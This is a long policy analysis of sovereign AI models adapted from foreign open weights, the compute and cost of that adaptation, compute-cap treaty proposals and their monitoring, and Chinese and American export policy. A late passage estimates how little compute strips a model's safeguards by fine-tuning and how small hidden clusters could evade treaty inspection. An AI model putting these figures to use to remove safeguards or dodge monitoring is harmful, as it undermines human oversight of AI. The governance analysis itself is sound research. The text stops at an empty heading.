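A state with enough compute can control a national model built on foreign open weights, but not the next one. It can run the model, keep its data at home and change how the model behaves. To get a successor near the frontier, it must either wait for somebody to publish a new base model or pay for a full training run itself. If new releases stop, the national model becomes a weaker alternative to an access bargain each year.

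### How a state adapts an open model

A national team starts by choosing a base, the finished model it will train further. It wants a strong one that knows something of the local languages, fits the available hardware and has a suitable licence. AI Singapore, the programme behind the SEA-LION models, has changed bases more than once. It moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 2025, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Less than a year later, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) described two new versions built on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models.

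Next, in continued pre-training, the team trains the base model to predict the next token in new text, much as its original developer did. *SEA-LION* describes how, for earlier versions, AI Singapore used a small program to pick out documents in Burmese, Khmer, Thai and other regional languages from a public archive of web pages. For version 4.8, it relied less on ordinary web text and more on questions with answers, worked reasoning, code and translated passages.

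The team may also change how the model splits text into tokens. If the original developer worked mostly with English, common English words will have their own tokens, while a Japanese sentence may break into many small pieces, making each request slower and more expensive. In an earlier model, the Japanese internet company Rakuten enlarged the vocabulary of a Mistral base from 32,000 tokens to 48,000, according to NVIDIA's *rakuten / rakutenai-7b-instruct*. New tokens have no learned meaning at first, so they need further training. Some developers now leave the vocabulary unchanged. AI Singapore kept Qwen's tokens, and *shisa-v2-qwen2.5-32b* reports that open models had become good enough at Japanese for the project to drop both larger vocabularies and continued pre-training.

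Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer requests. AI Singapore used about 8 million question-and-answer pairs for its 2025 Qwen version (AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*). In May 2026 it used distillation instead, training a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on the outputs of one with 397 billion (AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*). The Japanese company Abeja took another shortcut, training a Qwen model on Japanese text and then copying in the weight changes that had taught a related model to reason (*ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0*, 2025).

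Finally, the team tests the result in the local languages. AI Singapore runs each test eight times and counts a correct answer in the wrong language as a failure on its instruction-following test. It uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to grade conversations, so its judgement of what makes a good Thai or Malay conversation depends partly on an American model.

### What adaptation costs

Adapting a model takes a small fraction of the compute that went into the base. LatamGPT, a model for Latin America coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, the slides of the engineer who led its pre-training, estimates the compute with a standard rule:

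6 × 70 billion weights × 300 billion tokens = 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP

Florez puts the cost at $360,000, compared with $1.2 million for training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. But Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, according to Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. By the same rule, training the base model took at least 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 50 times as much as the adaptation. Singapore's 2025 version needed proportionally even less, adding 100 billion tokens to Qwen's 36 trillion, or about 0.3%.

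A budget that covers only the final training run is too small. *EstLLM* (2026) reports that continued pre-training on Estonian took 10,592 GPU-hours for one eight-billion-weight model and 15,744 for another. The project's experiments took roughly 100,000 GPU-hours in total, nearly four times as many as those two runs combined. Teams also have to collect text, clear the rights to it and pay people to check the answers.

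| National or regional model | Base | What the local team added |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4, Singapore (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 100 billion tokens in regional languages, then instruction tuning |
| Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan (2026) | DeepSeek V3 | Rakuten's own Japanese and English data |
| Abeja's reasoning model, Japan (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | Japanese text and reasoning training |
| LatamGPT, Latin America (2026) | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | About 300 billion tokens, then instruction tuning |
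| Apertus, Switzerland (2025) | None | The whole training run |

National branding can hide a foreign base model. Rakuten (2026) called its model Japan's largest and credited "the best from the open source community" without naming DeepSeek, whose model it built on. LatamGPT's model page does name Llama, but Latam-GPT's *LATAM GPT* describes the project as "the first foundation model created completely within Latin America", which is true of the development work but not of the Llama weights it started from.

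### Gains in local languages

Adaptation helps most when the base model is weak in the language. *PoETa v2* (2025) compares three models with their bases on Portuguese tests. Sabiá, trained on 10 billion Portuguese tokens, gained 12.5 points over Llama 1, whose developers had filtered out non-English text. Curió 7B was trained on ten times as much Portuguese text but gained only 5.3 points over Llama 2, which was already better at Portuguese. The gain was also large for Basque, a much smaller language. HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2* reports that its Basque version beat Meta's own by a wide margin and came third in a public contest, behind Claude and GPT-4.

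LatamGPT gained less and seems to have lost some general ability. CENIA published the weights in June 2026 without test results, so a researcher ran some independently. As vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, reports, LatamGPT did best on a large quiz about the region's food, wildlife, places and people, but only just:

| Test, in Spanish | LatamGPT | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
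|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Regional knowledge, 500 human-reviewed questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The fall in general ability is probably due to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Florez's slides also show a drop from 73% to 63% on a general knowledge test during development. The independent tests can't confirm this, because CENIA and Meta each did their own instruction tuning and CENIA has not released the version from before that stage. Most of the scores also come from a single run. Still, a government that adapts a model for its schools should check that the changes haven't made it worse at mathematics.

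### Four kinds of independence

A state that holds a model's weights needs suitable hardware to run it, but not always much. The May 2026 SEA-LION needs about 51 gigabytes of memory and runs on a single advanced chip. Rakuten AI 3.0, with 671 billion weights, runs in compressed form on eight of Nvidia's older H100s, according to rakuten-junliu's *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*.

LatamGPT's makers have the weights but rent the hardware. An engineer explains in NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* (2026) that they trained the first version with Amazon's help because they lacked computing capacity, though they want to do without Amazon's cloud in future. In October 2026 Microsoft promised $250,000 in cloud credits, valid until February 2027. CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT* reports that the model now runs on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft withdrew, CENIA would have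 to find and pay another host.

A hospital or ministry that runs its own model can use it without sending records abroad. Rakuten (2025) says it trained its model on its own machines and runs it in an isolated cloud that keeps all data inside the company. A closed model from a domestic company could also keep data in the country. But Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang argue that its users could still be cut off, so holding the weights matters even when the supplier is domestic.

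**Changing the model's behaviour.** A state can retrain a model to use local legal terms, follow its own rules or answer political questions differently, but it first has to find out how the model behaves. When Rakuten AI 3.0 came out, Japanese users noticed that it set out China's claim to disputed islands alongside Japan's and listed Japanese war crimes, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*. Those answers are weak evidence of Chinese bias, since an American model might well give them too. But they caused an argument in Japan on launch day, and a government would want to find such answers before then. A state that can change a model also has to make it safe. AI Singapore warns that its May version has had no safety training and leaves that to whoever deploys it.

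**Producing a successor.** Adapting a model teaches a team useful skills but does not give it the compute or methods to train the next base model. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus from scratch and published its weights, data and code. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* treats the Swiss model as proof that sovereign AI is possible, but warns that Latin America faces harder conditions. Other countries can build on this kind of openness. The Estonian team adapted both Apertus and Llama, and the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes how Portugal's developers reworked the last phase of pre-training of a European model, EuroLLM-9B.

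A successor that stays near the frontier needs far more hardware than Estonia or Portugal used. Japan's Noetra project plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*). Its data centre will draw 140 megawatts and is meant for models with trillions of weights (ServerNews, *Япония получит 140-МВт ЦОД с NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*). Japan would still depend on an American company for the chips. A survey of Latin American computing clusters counted 17,330 AI chips in the whole region. Chile had 2.1% of them, or about 360 (La Tercera, 2026, *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*). It has agreed to train the second LatamGPT with Brazil, which has 88%.

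The 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues falls between the compute used to adapt LatamGPT and the compute needed to train its base model from scratch. LatamGPT's continued pre-training used about an eighth of the ceiling, while training the base model would take at least six times the ceiling.

### How a frozen base ages

A model keeps its abilities as it ages, but it falls further behind the frontier, which advances about 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. While developers keep publishing new base models, a state can switch to a better one, as Singapore has done, and stay roughly 8 points behind. If all developers stopped publishing them, the state's newest base model would be about 22 points behind after a year and 36 after two. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points.

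The index formula given earlier shows what this means for different kinds of work. Take a slope of 0.2 (an invented value), a set of new tasks on which the current frontier model always scores 50%, and a set of routine tasks 20 points easier than the frozen model's own level:

| Time since releases stopped | Gap to the frontier | Frozen model on the newest tasks | Frozen model on routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
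| None | 8 points | 17% | 98% |
| One year | 22 points | 1% | 98% |
| Two years | 36 points | Under 0.1% | 98% |

LatamGPT shows how outdated a base model can become even while new open-weight models are being released. Llama 3.1 was about two years old when CENIA published LatamGPT, which is built on it. On the general test in Spanish, Gemma 4 beat Meta's version of Llama by 21 points with less than half as many weights. vgaraujov argues in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that the base model limits how well an adapted version can perform.

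A frozen base doesn't have to fall behind at the full pace, though. Developers can keep improving it through post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A state can also give the model a searchable store of recent documents, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned years ago. These methods take skill, and nobody seems to have measured how many index points a government team could recover with them.

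Local data stays useful longer than model weights. A good collection of Quechua or Thai text can train both the current base model and the next one. CENIA's head, Rodrigo Durán, even hopes LatamGPT will be short-lived, because he wants the world's leading models to use its data and tests to get better at Latin American questions (La Nación's *Inteligencia artificial*). But the data can't replace a new base model if nobody publishes one.

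### Whether to sign when the fallback is ageing

In the worked example, frontier access was worth 100 a year, the free model was worth 80 and the commitments cost 30, so the state refused. Suppose releases stop and the free model stays at 80. If better models raise the value of frontier access by 30% a year, that value passes 110 (80 plus 30) after about four months, and the state then gains by signing even without an added payment. At 7% a year, closer to the more cautious assumption used earlier, this takes about 17 months. If the state has no use for better models, frontier access never becomes valuable enough for it to sign without a payment.

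The last case is the best reply to the argument about ageing. Open models are already stronger than those used in the Nigerian and Kenyan field trials, and a tax office could still use a 2026 open model to help with letters in 2030. The reply is much weaker for cyber defence and for companies that compete abroad. A government with both kinds of work might keep the old model for its offices and bargain for frontier access only for the work that needs it.

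If the offer has no time limit, a state can use its free model now and sign when the model is no longer good enough, but it can get worse terms by waiting. Under the equal split described earlier, where the supplier values the commitments at 60, the supplier pays the state 35 a year when the free model is new. If the value of frontier access has risen to 130 after one year, the payment falls to 20, and after two years it falls almost to zero. A state that expects releases to stop should therefore negotiate early and ask for terms that last. A supplier with the same expectation has reason to wait, unless it needs the state's restraint immediately.

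## What would a state give up under an AI agreement when capable models are already public?

A state allowed to keep its open models would give up little of what it does with AI today. Under the strictest proposal, it would lose the right to train large new models, some freedom to adapt existing ones, and some control over its data centres. That loss would be small for a state that could never have built a frontier model, but large for one that already builds them.

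### What the proposals restrict

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed terms. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it bans above 10^23 FLOP. LatamGPT's continued pre-training used 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would have broken this rule. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer must disclose all its code and data. Singapore's 2025 adaptation of Qwen3-32B, at roughly 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, would have needed that approval.

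The lower limit is a response to open weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect many of these models to be public when an agreement starts. They think governments could not stop people from using them but could stop large modifications.

The draft also requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and to accept continuous checks there. It restricts research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

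Scholefield and colleagues propose audits instead of a ban. Developers would have to let auditors examine their models, security and management above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes would set the threshold, and states would pause any development the institutes found too risky. The thresholds in other proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest comes from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose main provision is a ban on development above an agreed amount of compute. If a limit that low covered further training, Singapore's project would have used about nineteen times the allowed compute.

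Finke assumes a cap on training compute, but assumes a far higher one when working out how much notice a departing state should give. The higher cap is roughly the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Audited above a threshold; pauses possible | Capped, with the cap rising in steps |
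| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Computing clusters | Declared and monitored above 16 H100s | Cloud providers report customers' use; inspections possible | Left to other proposals |
| Research | Some banned or monitored | No ban | No ban |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters | No terms given | Four months' notice |

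None of the three would ban publishing weights, although the draft treaty does ban publishing prohibited research. The treaty lets states keep running existing models. Finke likewise expects that states could still deploy systems at least as powerful as today's.

### A state with no prospect of frontier training

A country with a few data centres and a small AI industry would keep every model it had downloaded and give up the right to do training it could not have afforded. The rules on clusters would affect it more. A ministry that ran Kimi K3 on a server with eight B300s, which count as about 20 H100s, would have to declare the server. Scher and colleagues expect small clusters to be moved into larger monitored buildings and used remotely by their owners. The ministry could avoid these rules by running the older Kimi K2.6 on eight H200s, which have about the computing power of eight H100s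 and 1,128 gigabytes of memory, below the limit of 1,280.

A worldwide halt would also cut off the supply of better free models. If those models would have raised the country's $1 billion annual gain from AI by 30% a year, the halt would cost it $690 million a year by the end of the second year. At 7%, it would cost $145 million. But the country would lose this money whether or not it signed, because the halt depends on the United States and China. Signing would add only the inspections and the limits on adapting models. If the loss from these were 5 instead of the 30 in the worked example, the state would accept them for frontier access worth 20 more than its free model.

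A state that refused to join would also give something up. It would keep its weights but struggle to replace the chips that run them, because under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut off cloud computing and APIs.

### A state with a mid-sized developer

France and Japan would give up more. Under the draft treaty, their developers could train an eight-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but they could not train a model like Llama 3.1 70B from scratch. Even if the 27,500 chips planned for Japan's Noetra project were no faster than B300s, a training run on them would reach the treaty's compute limit in about ten hours. Japan could still run existing models on the chips, but it could not train the trillion-weight models the chips are meant for.

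Open weights reduce the loss, because a national developer could adapt the best published model and sell services based on it. Its foreign competitors would face the same limits, so they could not pull further ahead by training larger models. But the national developer would have little chance of catching up.

A state like this has the most reason to care which proposal it signs. Under the high cap that Finke supposes, its developer might lose nothing at first. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would require the developer to let a public body examine its models closely, possibly including the weights, but the developer could keep training unless the auditors objected.

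### A state that hosts a leading developer

Public models barely reduce what the United States would lose under an agreement, because it already has better ones. Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 66 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They concede that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

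Under the agreement, American companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train much larger ones to stay ahead. Open-weight developers might then close part of the gap through distillation and small post-training runs.

In return, the leading state would get restraint from its rivals. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Since the United States can't pause for long on its own without losing its lead, it would benefit greatly from China joining the agreement.

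Some proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else would be allowed to train. A leading state would then share control of frontier development instead of stopping it. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption.

### What is the option to build later worth?

The right to build a frontier model can be valuable even to a state that has no plans to build one. Suppose a state buys frontier access worth 100 a year, and there is a 20% chance that the supplier will eventually cut it off. A national programme could produce an equally good model for 40 a year. Starting now isn't worthwhile, because the state would spend 40 to avoid an expected loss of 20. But if the state can wait and build only after a cut-off, the option is worth, on average:

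0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12 a year

This assumes that the state can build a model as soon as it needs one, which exaggerates the option's value. Open weights reduce that value. If the state could use a free model worth 40, the programme would add only 60 at a cost of 40, and the option would be worth 4. If the free model were worth 80, the programme would add only 20, which is less than its cost, and the option would be worth nothing.

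A state with good open models therefore loses little by giving up the option, as long as those models stay close to the frontier. A halt that covered everyone would help keep them there. If a rival stayed outside the halt and kept training, the open models would fall behind and the option would become valuable again, so the agreement's terms for leaving matter.

The draft treaty has no end date. To leave, a state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, other members could sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. The state would keep its downloaded weights but have very little hardware for training.

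Finke recommends a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension if the parties still cannot agree on when to relax the limits. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. These terms preserve much more of the option, although a state that let its engineers leave during the five years could not use it quickly.

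### Military use, prestige and inspection

An agreement that allowed existing models would let armed forces keep running them offline. They would give up future improvements, and so would any rivals that signed. The danger comes from states that don't sign. According to Finke, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. A government could abandon a limit on AI for a similar reason.

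Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have an agreement cover military models too. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. That makes signing easier for states with such sites, but other members would be less sure of what happened there.

The prestige a state would give up is harder to value. Small adaptations of foreign weights would still allow national branding like Rakuten's, but a government that wants to be known for building a frontier model would not get comparable prestige from downloading one.

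For states that chose open weights to avoid depending on a foreign power, the largest concession may be giving up control over inspection. In the draft treaty, the United States and China are the only initial members of the governing council, and each has a veto. Inspectors from either country can block a training run above 10^22 FLOP. If the council suspects a state of a violation, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The checks may also include a way for the council to switch chips off remotely. A ministry that downloaded a model so that Washington couldn't cut it off might therefore have to let Washington and Beijing jointly shut down its servers.

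The audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose leave more control with national governments. National safety institutes would examine their own countries' models and recognise one another's results. States without an institute could use a regional one.

### How much is a signature worth to the others?

Public models reduce what a state gives up by signing, but they can also make its signature less valuable to the other parties. For example, a promise not to train larger models would not remove a capable hacking model such as GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer.

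Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Otherwise governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025, they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for running them to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Open models have improved considerably since then, so that judgement would need rechecking before anyone relied on it.

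A government that mainly fears hacking with today's models would gain little from another state signing an agreement, because those models are already public. The agreement would keep most of its value for a government that fears superintelligence, since nobody has published a superintelligent model.

The value of a signature also depends on who signs. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps two years. The obvious candidates are the states that host mid-sized developers, so their restraint matters a great deal, and they would have to give up real plans. When open weights are available, states that could not have built anything dangerous themselves give up the least by signing. Their signatures still have some value, since a small state might otherwise host another country's hidden data centre.

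### Further training of public weights

The draft treaty is weakest against further training of weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster a state need not declare, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They consider two years long enough to make training a forbidden new model impractical. But the limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 73 days.

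Inspectors would struggle to find such a cluster. Scher and colleagues warn that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and allow two years to register the smallest clusters that states must declare. Satellites and power readings don't help at that scale, so inspectors would depend on sales records, black-market monitoring and informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The lower figure is enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips.

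Monitoring a declared data centre may not be enough either. The draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, but some kinds of post-training could continue even with slower connections.

The memory limit gives some protection against hidden training. Kimi K3's weights alone exceed the 1,280 gigabytes allowed in an undeclared cluster, and training a model normally needs more memory than running it. Hidden training is therefore easiest with smaller models, which are usually less capable. It is unclear how much a run of 10^23 FLOP could improve one, though judging by GLM-5.3, gains from post-training can be substantial.

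Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the level at which the draft requires approval. The 16 chips could do it in under five minutes.

Tighter rules would reduce the gap, but states would give up more by signing. Scher and colleagues say the limit for undeclared clusters might have to fall to eight H100s. If the memory limit fell with it, the ministry running Kimi K2.6 on eight H200s would have to declare its server. A lower limit on post-training could also stop Singapore from adapting a model to Thai or Malay, and such adaptation is one of the main benefits open weights offer a country that can't train its own model.

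## Must leading developers stop releasing their best weights for a bargain to hold?

If an agreement limited training for everyone, leading developers could keep publishing weights, because they would soon have little better to publish. If the agreement held back only closed frontier models, open models would catch up in about seven months, and the promised access would then add nothing to what open models already offered. If the frontier kept advancing, withholding weights would make frontier access more valuable, but partly by leaving states that refused the bargain worse off.

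### A halt that leaves out open developers

Suppose an agreement freezes the closed models that American companies sell. Open-weight developers outside it keep improving by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the recent pace of the frontier. They start about 8 points behind:

8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or about seven months

In the worked example, frontier access was worth 100 a year and the free model 80. If every index point is worth the same, the gap is worth 20 a year at first and nothing after seven months. A small state might accept commitments that cost it 5 a year for this access. But after five months the gap would be 2 points, worth 5 a year, and the state would no longer gain by staying in. Over the five-year agreement that Finke recommends, the access would be worth about 6 in total, while the commitments would cost 25. A state that foresaw this would refuse at the start unless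 the supplier offered something else.

Seven months may be an underestimate. Open developers have kept pace partly by copying and distilling closed models, and they would have nothing new to copy if the frontier stood still. If their progress slowed by half, catching up would take 14 months. The supplier might also offer restricted models that are further ahead, and a 15-point lead would take 13 months to close. In either case, the access would lose its premium long before the five years were up.

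### When the limits bind everyone

The result depends on which developers can keep improving the models they offer:

| Who keeps improving | Gap after one year |
|---|---|
| Closed and open developers | 8 points |
| Open developers only | Open models lead by 6 points |
| Neither | 8 points |
| Closed developers only | 22 points |

If nobody may train a larger model, frontier access keeps roughly its present premium even though every developer is free to publish its weights. Open developers could still narrow the gap through distillation and permitted post-training. If their models improved by 2 points a year more than closed models did, they would catch up in four years.

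A worldwide cap on training compute can bind American developers much sooner than Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap of 10^26 would leave their developers room for runs five times as large. American companies would reach that cap first, since GPT-5 already used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. The ceiling of 10^24 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop both groups, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 used almost six times that much.

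### Why one releaser can be enough

A state needs only one good free model, so its outside option depends on the best one published. Suppose five open developers are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 points behind the frontier. If the best one stops publishing, the gap grows by 1 point. If the best four stop, it grows by 7 points, which is six months of frontier progress. If only the best one keeps publishing, the gap stays at 8 points.

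Promises of restraint are also hard to keep. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of keeping such a promise for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is 35%. The temptation to break it grows as other developers stop publishing, because the last one still publishing gets all the users who want a free model. A developer 30 points behind would do much less damage to the bargain, so the agreement needs only the capable developers.

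Most of those capable developers are Chinese, so Beijing could restrain many of them at once.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 entries to the country's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of the 23 entries that concern AI, the draft would ban six and require licences for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

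The licence requirement would apply to a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in mainstream public evaluations.

It covers the weights, important saved versions from training, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and inference.

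As of 20 October, ChinaTalk found four released Chinese models that met the size test, including Kimi K3, and none that met the compute test. DeepSeek and Z.ai had released no model above two trillion parameters, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed that size. A developer could design a model to stay just under it. The ranking test is harder to avoid because it can cover overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft names no ranking body, so a fairly weak but popular model might need a licence.

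Other entries depend on a model's data or purpose. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists proposed bans on models trained on China's "core data" and on AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence if it exceeded certain thresholds.

The commerce ministry explained the exceptions in answers that IT之家 reproduces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not apply to weights that states have already downloaded. Selling access through an API, an app or a website would also fall outside the rules. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the developer files.

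If the ministry keeps that promise, the draft would barely slow the supply of free models. But it would give Beijing notice of each major release and a procedure it could later tighten. The draft also favours API access, which a supplier can cut off, because installing a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre would need a licence. The ministry also promises easier technology exports among WAICO members for training, sharing technology and writing rules. If licences for non-members became slow, membership would be worth more, and China could use it in bargaining.

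One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or pass control of it to a foreign owner. This also applies to exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions of the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

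### What happened after the draft

Registration did not stop Chinese developers from publishing. An account run by the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, although at 2.8 trillion parameters the model is well over the size threshold. ChinaTalk pointed out that developers had a reason to hurry, because the final rules would exempt anything already public.

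The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), which the state-run Global Times published after the period ended, still calls the controls proposals and repeats the promise of automatic licences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes a proposal, but the law firm may have written it during the consultation. Registration continues until a revised list takes effect, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised exemptions as law before then.

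Some developers have become more cautious anyway. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the draft in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. For Alibaba the connection is plausible but unproven, because an API-only model would need no licence under the draft but also brings in revenue that a free download doesn't. Alibaba's decision did little to weaken the best free alternative, because K3.1 Pro's weights were already public.

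### American policy and company practice

The United States has supported open weights at home while restricting the chips that Chinese developers use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backs open-weight models. A national security memorandum from June 2026 lets agencies adapt open-source systems when commercial access does not suit their needs. It also requires them to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling mission systems. Other governments want open weights for much the same reason.

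In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, Washington seemed to be considering a ban on the most advanced Chinese models, according to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's account of an Axios report. By mid-October, it had neither imposed a general ban nor used the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, against Chinese open-weight companies accused of distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

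The November rule on remote access to chips may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not stop developers from publishing them. China's foreign ministry replied that the country "will take necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A stricter final export list could be one such measure, though there is no sign that Beijing has chosen it.

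An American ban on Chinese models would do little to support an access bargain. It could keep the models out of American offices, but a ministry in Nairobi could still download them. The US government could also forbid American companies to publish weights, but that would leave Chinese and French developers to supply everyone else.

Developers have waited very different lengths of time before releasing weights. Commey records that OpenAI announced the largest version of GPT-2 and published it 264 days later. OpenAI released gpt-oss on the day it announced the model, after testing what hostile fine-tuning could do to it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it began selling access. At the frontier's present pace, a delay of 264 days would add about 10 points to the gap, while eleven days would add less than half a point.

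Closed developers can also try to slow their followers directly. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing parts of a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation. If such defences work, open models will fall further behind even if no one agrees to withhold weights.

### Whom does withholding delay?

The usual case for withholding a dangerous model is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Commey's paper tests this with a mathematical model of one developer, two kinds of attacker and many scattered defenders. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. While the developer withholds its weights, the chance that sophisticated attackers or defenders have found an adequate substitute after t years is:

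1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. Commey assumes that the rates stay constant, that the groups search independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, the attackers would have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and the defenders a 50% chance. Immediate publication would therefore raise the defenders' chances by 50 percentage points and the attackers' by 39.

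Withholding a model's weights gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. Publishing the weights may still be worse, because opportunistic attackers have few substitutes and could gain almost the model's full capability from a free download.

Commey compares permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few safeguards. Under Commey's illustrative values, early access for defenders ranks best, slightly ahead of safeguarded publication. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded publication is most often best (43.6%), followed by early access for defenders (31.3%), controlled access (18.3%) and publication with few safeguards (6.8%). Controlled access does much better when opportunistic misuse is severe.

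These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy will work. Widening the ranges raises the share for controlled access to 32.3%. The paper also leaves out any benefit from a treaty that withholding might help to preserve. A government that valued such a treaty highly would have more reason to withhold weights than the results suggest.

In the model, restraint by several developers also adds little delay if a much faster route to a substitute stays open, because the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose a foreign developer provides a substitute every six months on average, a rate of 2 a year, and three slower routes each have a rate of 0.25 a year. The average wait is then 4.4 months. Closing all three slow routes lengthens it only to six months, while closing just the fast one lengthens it to 16.

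### Where users go when models are withheld

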